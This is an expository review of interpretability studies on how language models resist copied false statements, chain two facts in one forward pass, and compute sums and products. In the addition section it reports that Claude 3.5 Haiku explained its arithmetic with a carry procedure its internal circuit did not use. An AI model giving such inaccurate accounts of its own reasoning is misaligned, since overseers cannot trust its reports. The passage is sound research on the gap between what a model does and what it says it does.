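The two heads seem to oppose copying of any kind, whether or not the copied statement is true. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reproduced most of the original results, then replaced the false statement about Google with a true one, that Apple developed the iPhone. Heads that detect falsehoods should have no effect on this prompt. But with the attention multiplied by 10, both GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B gave the true answer less than 70% of the time. Pythia usually wrote "the" or "also" instead.

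Campregher and colleagues also found that 62% of the GPT-2 prompts had the true answer inside the subject's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". With the attention multiplied by 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer for 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others, so about five in six of the true answers came from prompts that contained the answer. Much of GPT-2's apparent recall may have been copying from the subject's name. The difference between the two groups of prompts was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, where the change in attention raised true answers from about 30% to 40% on prompts without the answer in the name.

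Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found another flaw in the data. Without the false statement, GPT-2 small put the true answer first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, although the original study had meant to include only such cases. They rebuilt the dataset and still got a similar result, so the flaw doesn't explain the effect. They then varied the wording. The table gives GPT-2 small's true answers as a share of all true and false answers, before and after they multiplied the attention of the two heads by 5:

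| Prompt | Unmodified | Attention multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with "Review" | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| Starts with "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.2% |
| Starts with "Validate" | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| Starts with "Redefine", then asks a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

In the last row, the prompt uses the question "What company developed iPhone?" instead of repeating the sentence. This rewording had about as much effect as changing the heads. The original prompt strongly favours copying because its second sentence repeats the first word for word, which is the pattern that induction heads continue. The 94.0% leaves out about 1,400 prompts for which the modified model gave neither answer. Counting those, the model gave the true answer 64% of the time.

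The important heads also vary with the subject matter. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found that head 5 in layer 24 favoured the copied answer when the answer was a place and the true answer when it was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was close to zero, so a search based on averages would miss it.

The result carried over least well to Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that is only slightly larger than Pythia-6.9B. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that clearly favoured copying, while support for the true answer was spread over many heads. Switching off the copying head, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either Llama spreads this work more widely, or the method missed the heads that matter. The second is a serious possibility because the method counts only what each head adds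 directly to the logits. Llama also started with a lower share of true answers than Pythia-6.9B, which started at 30% on a different set of prompts. That is a reason to doubt that newer models in general resist false statements better.

All the experiments with false statements used base models. Chat training might change the outcome considerably, because it teaches a model to treat a user's claims differently from its own text. The newest model in the experiments on unknown names or false statements dates from 2024, so the results don't show how often the strongest systems of 2026 make these mistakes. The results also leave out names that the model knows only a little about. Ferrando and colleagues discarded those names, which may be the most likely to produce errors like the one about Karpathy. None of the experiments gave the model a statement about an unknown person. If a prompt states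 that Michael Batkin plays tennis, the model can only get the answer by copying it, and a model that has become better at resisting false statements might do worse here.

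## Two facts chained in one forward pass

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to know that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The prompt doesn't mention Texas, the "bridge entity" that links the two facts. Unless the model writes out "Texas" first, it must retrieve both facts in one forward pass. Models often fail at this even when they correctly answer a separate question about each fact.

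### Replacing Texas with California

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't prove it took two steps, because the model could have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin from the many texts that mention both. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an attribution graph for this prompt and grouped features with similar meanings by hand. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. The "Texas" group and the capitals group together promote "Austin".

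The researchers tested the graph by inhibiting one group at a time in the real model. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the group that promotes capitals made the model give completions that weren't capitals. We would expect these results if the model works out the state and the type of answer separately and then combines them.

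Swapping the state inside the model gave stronger evidence. The researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", which has no special connection to Sacramento, so the model must have used the state to find the capital. Some swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, but they needed a stronger intervention.

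However, the researchers found that Haiku also has a shortcut, a direct association alongside the two-step route. The swap doesn't measure how much each contributes when nobody interferes. They also say that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. The experiment is good causal evidence that a commercial model can chain two facts, but it doesn't show how often models do so.

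### Right answers without a bridge

Shortcuts make it difficult to measure how often a model chains two facts in one forward pass. Suppose a model is asked for the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge between the two facts is 1984, and the answer is the United States. But a model could give this answer without working out the year, because Johansson's name often appears near "United States" in its training text or because the United States is a good guess for any question about a country. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset called SOCRATES to exclude both shortcuts.

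They searched about 4.8 billion documents, as a stand-in for the training data that companies don't release, and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same document. They also removed a question for any model that could answer it with the subject left out, for example when "the person" replaced Johansson's name. They then calculated

latent composability = (two-step questions answered correctly) / (two-step questions for which the model knows both facts)

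after discarding guessable questions and any responses in which the model wrote out the bridge or listed several candidates.

Among the best of the 41 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 8.4% and GPT-4o only 7.6%, although GPT-4o reached 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning. Scores averaged about three times as high on a similar set of questions without these precautions. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family.

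Scores depended heavily on the type of bridge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% and GPT-4o 84.5% when the bridge was a country, but 6.7% and 5.7% when it was a year. The low overall score reflects almost entirely the year questions, which make up 6,975 of the 7,232 questions in SOCRATES. Only 166 questions have a country as the bridge, so the high scores for countries come from a small sample.

Yang and colleagues suggest that models do better with countries because training text more often presents facts about countries together. They also looked inside Mistral 7B, a small open model, and found that a vector representing the bridge appeared more often when the bridge was a country.

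The researchers could search OLMo 7B's training data. Of the 110 questions for which the model knew both facts at some point in training and probably wasn't guessing, it answered 13 correctly at some point. For 12 of those 13, it learned the separate facts before the combined answer. So even a small model can chain facts it has never seen together, but it rarely does.

### When the bridge comes too late

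A model can store two facts and still fail to combine them, because the layers that retrieve the second fact may run before the model has retrieved the first. Suppose a 32-layer model retrieves state capitals in layers 8 to 15. If the prompt contains "Texas", those layers can retrieve Austin. If the prompt instead contains "the state containing Dallas" and the model doesn't identify Texas until layer 18, the layers that retrieve capitals have already run. The model would need a second copy of the capital fact in a later layer.

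In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in six open models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each model, they compared questions it got right with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts. They removed questions the model could answer without the song title or without the words "the performer of". Yang and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out every association between subject and answer.

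A method called Patchscopes can show where a representation of John Lennon first appears in the model. It takes the vector at the end of "Imagine" and inserts it into another prompt containing short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder. If the model then describes John Lennon, the vector contained enough information to identify him. This happened for 41% to 78% of questions, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly, and usually in the lower layers. Yoko Ono could be decoded in later layers, at the last token of the original prompt. Attention carried information between the two positions mostly in the middle layers.

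The researchers then tried to repair the failures by back-patching. They saved a vector from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and put the vector into an earlier layer at the same position. In the Dallas example, they would take the vector that represents Texas at layer 18 and insert it at layer 6, so that layers 8 to 15 could use it. The method doesn't add any information from outside the model or require anyone to know the bridge.

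| Model | Layers | Bridge first readable, correct answers | Bridge first readable, wrong answers | Failures repaired at end of "Imagine" | Failures repaired at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
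| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The third and fourth columns give the average layer at which the researchers could first read the bridge. A late bridge can't be the whole explanation for the failures. It fits LLaMA 3 8B well, where the bridge appeared three layers later when the model failed. But in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures, and Pythia 6.9B had the highest repair rate. Back-patching also gives the model more layers in which to process a vector, which could help when the bridge was on time but faint.

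The repair rates are also generous, because Biran and colleagues counted a failure as repaired if any combination of a later and an earlier layer gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such combinations, so some may succeed by luck. The rates show how many failures the right patch could fix, but nobody would know in advance which patch to use. The researchers say that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions and that writing out the steps would work far better.

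Results on longer chains also cast doubt on a strict order of steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same reading method to questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, earlier than the first bridge, which became readable at the subject at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues propose that the lower layers recall many related items at once and that attention in higher layers selects among them.

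Their results also support this. When Llama 3 8B knew every separate fact, it correctly answered 59% of two-step questions, 41% of three-step questions and 41% of four-step questions. If each step were another chance to fail, four-step questions should be harder than three-step ones. But the questions may differ in other ways, and shortcuts could also produce an early answer. On two-step questions, Liu and colleagues found the usual order, with the bridge before the answer.

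### Teaching a model two new facts

To eliminate shortcuts, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on facts about invented people and cities. A model learned, for example, that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. It was then asked, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

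The researchers made 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data also contained the combined question and its answer, so that the model could learn how to chain facts. For the other 243, the training data contained only the separate facts, each in 30 different wordings. After training, all four models could recall the separate facts and could usually combine them in writing. But when they had to answer the combined questions for those 243 chains immediately, they did no better than chance.

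The researchers then tested whether the model failed because the facts were in the wrong layers. They trained only layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B on the facts about spouses and only layers 12 to 24 on the facts about birthplaces, so that the model would store them in the right order. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the procedure also made the model worse at recalling the separate facts, which could also have lowered accuracy. Even without this test, the wrong order seems unlikely to explain the failure by itself. Facts stored in random layers would be in a usable order about half of the time, so accuracy would be near 50% if order were the only problem.

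In another attempt, they added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

Results improved when the two facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and also when one fact was real. For example, Llama 3 8B might learn that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and already know that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled the new fact over 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the combined questions, but would have scored about 65% if it had combined every pair of facts it knew. The 20% is still clear evidence of chaining, because Nadia doesn't exist and so there was no shortcut to learn.

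Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model fails to combine invented facts because it uses one vector to output the bridge and another to look up facts about it, and nothing in training makes the two alike. When the model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to produce a vector that makes it output "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to look up a city from the vector it computes when "Hay" is in its input.

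As a made-up example, suppose a model is asked where Russ's spouse, Hay, was born. It outputs "Hay" when a vector points along (1, 0), but its lookup for Hay's birthplace responds to vectors along (0, 1). Retrieving Russ's spouse produces (1, 0), which is enough to output "Hay". The dot product of that vector with the lookup's key is 1·0 + 0·1 = 0, so the lookup returns nothing. If the model writes "Hay", the next forward pass processes it as an ordinary input token and produces (0, 1), so the lookup returns the city.

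*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) supports this explanation with a simple remedy. It adds training sequences in which the model sees a bridge entity and has to output the same entity. These sequences contain no new facts, but they encourage the model to connect the entity's two roles. Small transformers trained this way can answer two-step questions that they otherwise fail.

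The hypothesis doesn't immediately explain why one real fact helps, and Balesni and colleagues leave that question open. Ordinary training text may use "Scala" many times both as an answer and as a subject, which would give the model some connection between the two roles that it lacks for the fictional "Hay".

### A fact the model can state but not use

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tests this idea more directly in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Shi fine-tunes a model on a changed fact, such as a person's new citizenship of Japan, then asks for the head of state of that person's country. The models recall the new fact 97% to 100% of the time, but they answer only about 30% of 213 such questions correctly, compared with 51% to 54% for the same chains with the original facts. In 25% to 56% of their errors, they answer with the bridge, for example "Japan"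 when asked for a person.

Shi then gives the model "This is about Japan", saves the vector at "Japan", and inserts it at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of [person]" in the original question. On questions worded as sentences to complete, this raises Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on how it learned the fact, to about 55%. Inserting a vector for the old country or an unrelated one gives at most 20%. The model can evidently find the head of state once it has a suitable vector for the country, so the problem is the vector that fine-tuning produces.

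The layer where the vector is inserted also matters. In an unedited Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, inserting the right vector in the right format helps in layers 2 to 10 but fails in late layers. A vector in the wrong format fails even in layers 2 to 10.

This suggests a different way to teach the fact. Let h be the model's vector at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" the person, and let e be the original model's vector when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence, at the same layer. Shi adds a penalty to the training objective:

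penalty = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

The penalty is zero when the two vectors are identical. A second penalty keeps the vectors for other people where they were. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B answers 71% of the 213 questions correctly, compared with 54% with its original facts. The other two models reach 62% and 63%. These results come from a recent preprint by a single author. The bridges are entities that the models already knew, so the method might not work on the fully invented chains of Balesni and colleagues.

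### Which facts an eight-layer model can chain

In a pretrained model, it is hard to know which facts appeared together in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* by training an 8-layer transformer from scratch on symbols. The symbols represent 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and each of 40,000 random facts links one entity to another by one relation. The model trains on every fact separately, and also on 273,600 two-step chains built from 95% of the facts. The remaining 2,000 facts never appear in a chain during training.

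The researchers then tested chains that were not in the training data. The table sorts them by whether each fact had appeared in some other chain. The last column gives results for a version of the model that reuses its weights, which I'll call the shared-weight model:

| First fact seen in chains? | Second fact seen in chains? | Standard model | Shared-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | about 100% | 100% |
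| No | Yes | over 80% | 97% |
| Yes | No | near zero | 97% |
| No | No | near zero | 84% |

Whether the standard model can chain two facts depends on the second fact. It can use "Texas → Austin" as the second step of a new chain if that fact was the second step of some chain in its training data, but not if the fact appeared there only by itself, even though the model can still recall it.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues first used the logit lens, which showed the bridge clearly by layer 5. They then tested whether the model represents the same bridge in the same way when it comes from different facts. In the earlier example, this means patching the layer-5 vector for Texas from a prompt about Houston into a question about Dallas. Early in training, the patch usually made the model answer incorrectly. Later, the model answered correctly despite the patch, and its accuracy on new chains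 rose at about the same time. Patches from facts that had never appeared in chains began to work later still, as accuracy rose on chains that start with such facts. Replacing the vector with noise caused many more errors, so the model did depend on it.

This explains why the first fact carries over to new chains. For the second fact, the researchers asked what the upper layers learn to do. If h₅ is the vector at layer 5 and h₈ is the vector at the last layer, they looked for a single matrix W such that

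h₈ ≈ W h₅

and tested it on examples they hadn't used to find W. For separate facts, the fit was almost perfect. By layer 5 the model has already retrieved the answer, so the upper layers only have to convert it into the output format. For two-step questions, the fit was much worse, because the upper layers still have to combine the bridge with the second relation.

The researchers also blocked attention in three layers at a time, because a good linear fit doesn't prove that the upper layers don't use the earlier tokens. For separate facts, blocking attention from the relation to the subject greatly reduced accuracy only in the lower layers. For two-step questions, blocking attention to the bridge in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The model therefore looks up separate facts in its lower layers but has to look up the second fact in a chain in its upper layers. Training on a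 fact by itself doesn't teach the upper layers to look it up.

The researchers tested this conclusion with two repairs. In the first, they trained only layers 6 to 8 on the 2,000 neglected facts, feeding in vectors for the subject and relation instead of words. This greatly improved accuracy on chains that had failed, even though they showed the model no new chains.

The second repair was to make the top four layers use the same weights as the bottom four, so that the input passes through the same block twice, a design called a looped transformer. The model can then look up on the second pass any fact it has learned to look up on the first. Sharing the weights also made the bridge more like an ordinary input, raising its cosine similarity to the vector the entity has when the model reads it in layer 1 from about 0 to 0.81.

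The size of the improvement is less certain for the hardest chains, because an appendix reports about 60% accuracy for the shared-weight model instead of 84%. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, accuracy was 62% to 66% for these chains and 74% to 79% when only the second fact had never appeared in a chain.

### Wrong layer or wrong format

These results support the main claim of the "too late" account, that once the bridge is available, the remaining layers can't retrieve the second fact. But in the eight-layer model, the bridge is ready by layer 5 whether or not the chain succeeds, so the failure comes from what the later layers learned. The same may be true of Pythia 6.9B, where the bridge appeared no later in failures than in successes but back-patching often helped.

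Sharing weights resembles back-patching because both let the model process the bridge with weights that can look up ordinary facts. But back-patching doesn't change the weights, so when it works, the lower layers must already be able to use a vector from a higher layer. A bridge in the wrong format therefore can't explain every failure in pretrained models. Sharing weights during training puts the fact in the right place and also changes the format of the bridge, so its success doesn't show which of the two changes the model needed.

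*DiscoLoop* (2026) comes closer to separating the effects of wrong layer and wrong format. In its looped transformer, the first pass produces a readable bridge and the second pass can in principle retrieve every fact, yet the model still combines facts imperfectly. Making the bridge more like an input embedding improves the results. So the format can cause errors even when the right layers are available, which is consistent with what Balesni and colleagues found when they tried to store facts in the right order and failed to fix the problem. I would treat wrong layer and wrong format as causes that can occur together.

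Looping doesn't always solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues used almost seven two-step training examples for every separate fact. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), a looped model trained with only two or four per fact failed on chains whose facts it had seen only separately. Ordinary text probably contains few two-step examples for most obscure facts.

*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) studies Ouro, a family of looped language models pretrained in the ordinary way. On questions about facts in the prompt, such as "What color is in Bob's box?", the first pass answers nearly all the one-step versions but fails on 42% of the two-step ones in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 35% in the 2.6-billion-parameter model. Later passes correct some of these failures. On natural questions, later passes help less in the larger model and not at all in the smaller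 one.

### How far immediate answers have improved

Small models can struggle even when the prompt contains every fact they need. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* trains models of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and gives them seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that another person was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about when one of those other people was born. Guessing among the three years would score 33%. The best transformers score about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removes most of that advantage.

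The strongest commercial models do much better at chaining facts from memory. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reported in January 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly when it had to respond immediately. Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, scored 31% and 7%. Gemini's score was about twice as high on two-step questions and nearly five times as high on three-step questions.

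We can't compare these scores directly with the best models' 8% on SOCRATES, because the questions are different. SOCRATES consists almost entirely of questions about years, and the same 2024 models scored over 80% when the bridge was a country, so a different mix of questions could change a model's score more than a new generation of models does. Researchers haven't traced the individual steps in Gemini 3 Pro as they have in the small open models, so it isn't clear whether it finds the bridge earlier, stores more facts in its upper layers, or represents the bridge in a format those layers can use.

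## How models add and multiply in one forward pass

A model has to store facts about Dallas one at a time, but sums follow a general rule. A large model could memorize all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but there are a million sums of two numbers below 1,000, and each extra digit multiplies the total by 100. A model that adds well might therefore have learned a general procedure, or a collection of partial rules that together usually give the right answer. Researchers have looked for the mechanism mostly in open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using problems like "36 + 59 =" that the model has to answer with its next token.

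### From the numbers to the answer

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) used activation patching to find where GPT-J computes the answer to an arithmetic question. They took two questions that differed only in their numbers, such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" and the same question with another pair, and replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time, at one position, with the output from the other question.

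Three groups of layers had large effects: the first MLP layer at the positions of the two numbers, attention in layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and the MLP layers around layer 20 at the last token. This suggests that attention brings the numbers to the end of the prompt and the later MLP layers compute the result there.

One test of whether a layer carries the result used pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Copying a layer's activations from one question to the other should still affect the model's output if the layer carries the numbers being added, but should change very little if it carries only the result. When the answers differed, the MLP layers in the second half of the network accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLP layers at the last token (on a logarithmic scale). When the answers were the same, their share fell to 4.4%. The effect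 of attention stayed in much the same layers. Three other models, with up to 7 billion parameters, showed a similar fall.

When Stolfo and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-J with factual questions, the late MLP layers at the last token had a share of only 4.2%. The largest effects came from early layers at the subject, as Meng and colleagues had found. The late layers' share was also low, at 8.7%, when the model only had to repeat a number from the prompt, so they do more in arithmetic than output numbers.

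### Neurons with narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines individual neurons to explain how a model's layers do arithmetic. It covers GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The main results come from the 8-billion-parameter model, on prompts that model answers correctly, such as "226 − 68 =".

A probe could read the answer accurately only at the last token and from layer 16 onwards. In each MLP layer from 16 onwards, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron in layer 24 is most active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and the vector it adds raises the scores of those results. Others respond, for example, when the first number is even or falls in a certain range.

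No single rule like this gives the answer, but several together can. Suppose one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, a second favours results that end in 8, and a third favours results from 140 to 165. The first two both favour 158, 168 and 178, and of these the third favours only 158. Pythia-2.8B combines partial answers in much the same way when it names the country the Colosseum is in.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule of this kind. Their matching was a little lenient, because they wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons and accepted an overlap of 60% between the prompts that activate a neuron and the prompts that fit the rule. Their ablation experiments, in which they switched neurons off, are better evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the rule from 95% by an average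 of 29 points, and lowered it less on other prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to a particular problem brought accuracy close to zero, far lower than when the same number of important neurons were removed at random.

The same test worked on snapshots from earlier in Pythia's training, so the rules don't seem to have replaced an earlier method. The researchers conclude that these models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers.

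### Numbers as angles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) started from the vectors instead of the neurons and found something closer to an algorithm. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

In all three, the vector for a number a is approximately a matrix C times a short list of values:

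h(a) ≈ C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first value grows steadily with a. Each cosine and sine pair gives a point on a circle, which returns to its starting place each time a increases by T. A line combined with one circle makes a helix. This shape has four circles, so the researchers call it a generalized helix.

Adding two numbers then amounts to adding angles, as on a clock. On the circle with T = 10, each unit is 360° / 10 = 36°. To add 6 and 9:

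6 × 36° = 216°

9 × 36° = 324°

216° + 324° = 540°, which is the same direction as 540° − 360° = 180°

180° / 36° = 5

So the sum ends in 5, but 5, 15 and 25 are all at the same point on this circle. On the circle with T = 100, each unit is 3.6°, and the sum is 21.6° + 32.4° = 54°, which is 15 units. That circle alone could give the answer if the angles were exact, but an error of only 3.6° would turn 15 into 14 or 16. Neighbouring numbers are ten times as far apart on the circle with T = 10, so it can correct small errors in the T = 100 circle.

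A test on GPT-J supports this explanation for why a model would use circles. The researchers fitted a straight line to its number vectors and added numbers along the line. The line fitted almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997, but adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100. GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time on these sums.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in the fitted helix for a number instead of its real vector. In GPT-J, the real vector raised the right answer's logit by 8.34, and the helix raised it by 7.21. Vectors compressed to the same number of dimensions with a standard method raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, and removing the helix from the vectors reduced the model's performance about as much as removing the vectors entirely. This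 is strong causal evidence that GPT-J uses the information in the helix to add.

They then traced how the model computes the sum. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both numbers' helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer. These locations agree well with the earlier patching results for GPT-J.

One step is missing from this account. To combine two angles x and y, a network could use the identity

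cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

but the researchers couldn't find this calculation in the model. They know what goes into layers 14 to 18 and what comes out, but not how those layers get from one to the other. The helix for the sum also fits Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models, so the most accurate of the three may partly use another method.

### One path for size and one for the last digit

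Anthropic's researchers studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, first in *Circuit Tracing* and then in the companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues. They built an attribution graph for "36 + 59 =" and found two parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the result. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates one for sums that end in 5. Suppose the first path favours results from 88 to 97. The only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together determine the answer.

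When a user asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The graph for that conversation contained the same two paths as before and no sign of this procedure. Lindsey's team suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that its method of adding developed separately during training. The evidence for this mismatch is convincing but incomplete, because the graph covers only part of the computation and can't completely rule out a carry elsewhere in the model.

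The feature for 6 and 9 also turned up in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one list of references, a journal's volume number was 36 and the year before its first volume was 1959, so the correct next token was the year 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18. This shows that the feature affects the result and that Haiku uses it for more than sums written with a plus sign.

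### Whether the three accounts conflict

To a large extent, these studies describe the same computation at different levels. Consider a neuron whose input depends on two numbers a and b like this:

input = cos(2π(a + b − 5) / 10)

The input is highest when a + b is 5, 15, 25 and so on. If the neuron responds only to high inputs, it detects sums that end in 5 by reading one circle of the helix. A neuron that reads the circle with T = 100 would instead respond to a range of sums. Haiku's paths combine these two kinds of information.

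Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this description on the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons. They replaced each neuron's input with a sum of waves in a, b and a + b, and kept roughly 75% of the performance achieved with the real inputs. So a neuron whose plotted activity looks like a rule can also look like part of a clock when a researcher analyses its input.

The main disagreement is about how the model combines the two numbers. If it uses the trigonometric identity, the same operation works for any pair, and it can fairly be called an algorithm. If it has memorized that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, and that numbers near 36 and 60 add up to about 96, it is using lookup tables, although far smaller ones than a table of all sums. Haiku's features look like lookup tables, and nobody has isolated the identity in GPT-J, so the evidence so far favours lookup tables. The models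 may differ, since these researchers didn't apply all three methods to any one of them.

### Wrong sums and missed carries

GPT-J fails on about a fifth of two-digit sums. When it gives a wrong number, the number is 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Missed carries don't seem to explain the answers that are 10 too low. If they did, these errors should occur mainly when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were no more common among these errors than among others.

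They suspect the last stage, in which the model converts the helix into an answer. The final scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score highly. The scores also slope downwards as numbers get larger, which would explain why the model errs more often on the low side. In a model with two paths like Haiku's, misjudging the size would also put the answer off by 10. If the first path favoured results from 84 to 93 for 36 + 59, the model would answer 85 instead of 95.

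The study of narrow rules also found that when Llama 3 8B got a problem wrong, more of its neurons had rules that fitted the problem than when it got one right, but together they raised the right answer's logit slightly less. The comparison used only 50 right and 50 wrong answers.

All these problems involve numbers that fit into one token. Longer numbers take several tokens, and then carries do matter, because a model normally writes the highest digits first, while carries start from the lowest. Suppose a model writes the answer to 147 + 255 = 402 one digit at a time. The hundreds add up to 3, the tens to 9 and the ones to 12. The carry from the ones raises the tens to 10, and the carry from the tens raises the hundreds to 4. The model therefore has to take the ones into account to get the first digit right.

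*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that models look only one place ahead when they add. For two random numbers, this is usually enough, because the next place leaves the carry undecided only when its digits add up to 9, which happens 10% of the time. With four numbers, the carry from the lower places can be as large as 3, so the next place leaves the carry undecided whenever its sum ends in 7, 8 or 9, which happens 30% of the time. This would explain why models do worse at adding several numbers at once. The paper calculates the highest accuracy that a model with this limit could reach and compares the limit's predictions with models' answers. A good match would be only behavioural evidence, since a different mechanism could produce the same mistakes.

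### Why long multiplication is harder

In multiplication, a single digit of the answer can depend on most of the digits in the problem. Let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of the two numbers, counting from zero at the ones. The partial products for place k are those with i + j = k, and their sum is

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ over all i + j = k

Adding the carry from the place below gives a running sum:

tₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

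The last digit of tₖ is the digit of the answer, and the rest of it is the next carry, rₖ. For 2,347 × 5,618, the calculation goes as follows:

| Place | Partial products | Their sum | Running sum | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7×8 | 56 | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| Tens | 7×1 + 4×8 | 39 | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 7×6 + 4×1 + 3×8 | 70 | 74 | 4 | 7 |
| Thousands | 7×5 + 4×6 + 3×1 + 2×8 | 78 | 85 | 5 | 8 |
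| Ten thousands | 4×5 + 3×6 + 2×1 | 40 | 48 | 8 | 4 |
| Hundred thousands | 3×5 + 2×6 | 27 | 31 | 1 | 3 |
| Millions | 2×5 | 10 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Ten millions | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 13,185,446. Its thousands digit depends on the four partial products in its own row and, through the carry, on the six above them. If we change the second number from 5,618 to 5,619, the answer becomes 13,187,793, and the thousands digit goes from 5 to 7 while the first digit stays the same. The middle digits are harder to compute than the first digit, which the rough size of the two numbers nearly always determines, or the ones digit, which needs only one product.

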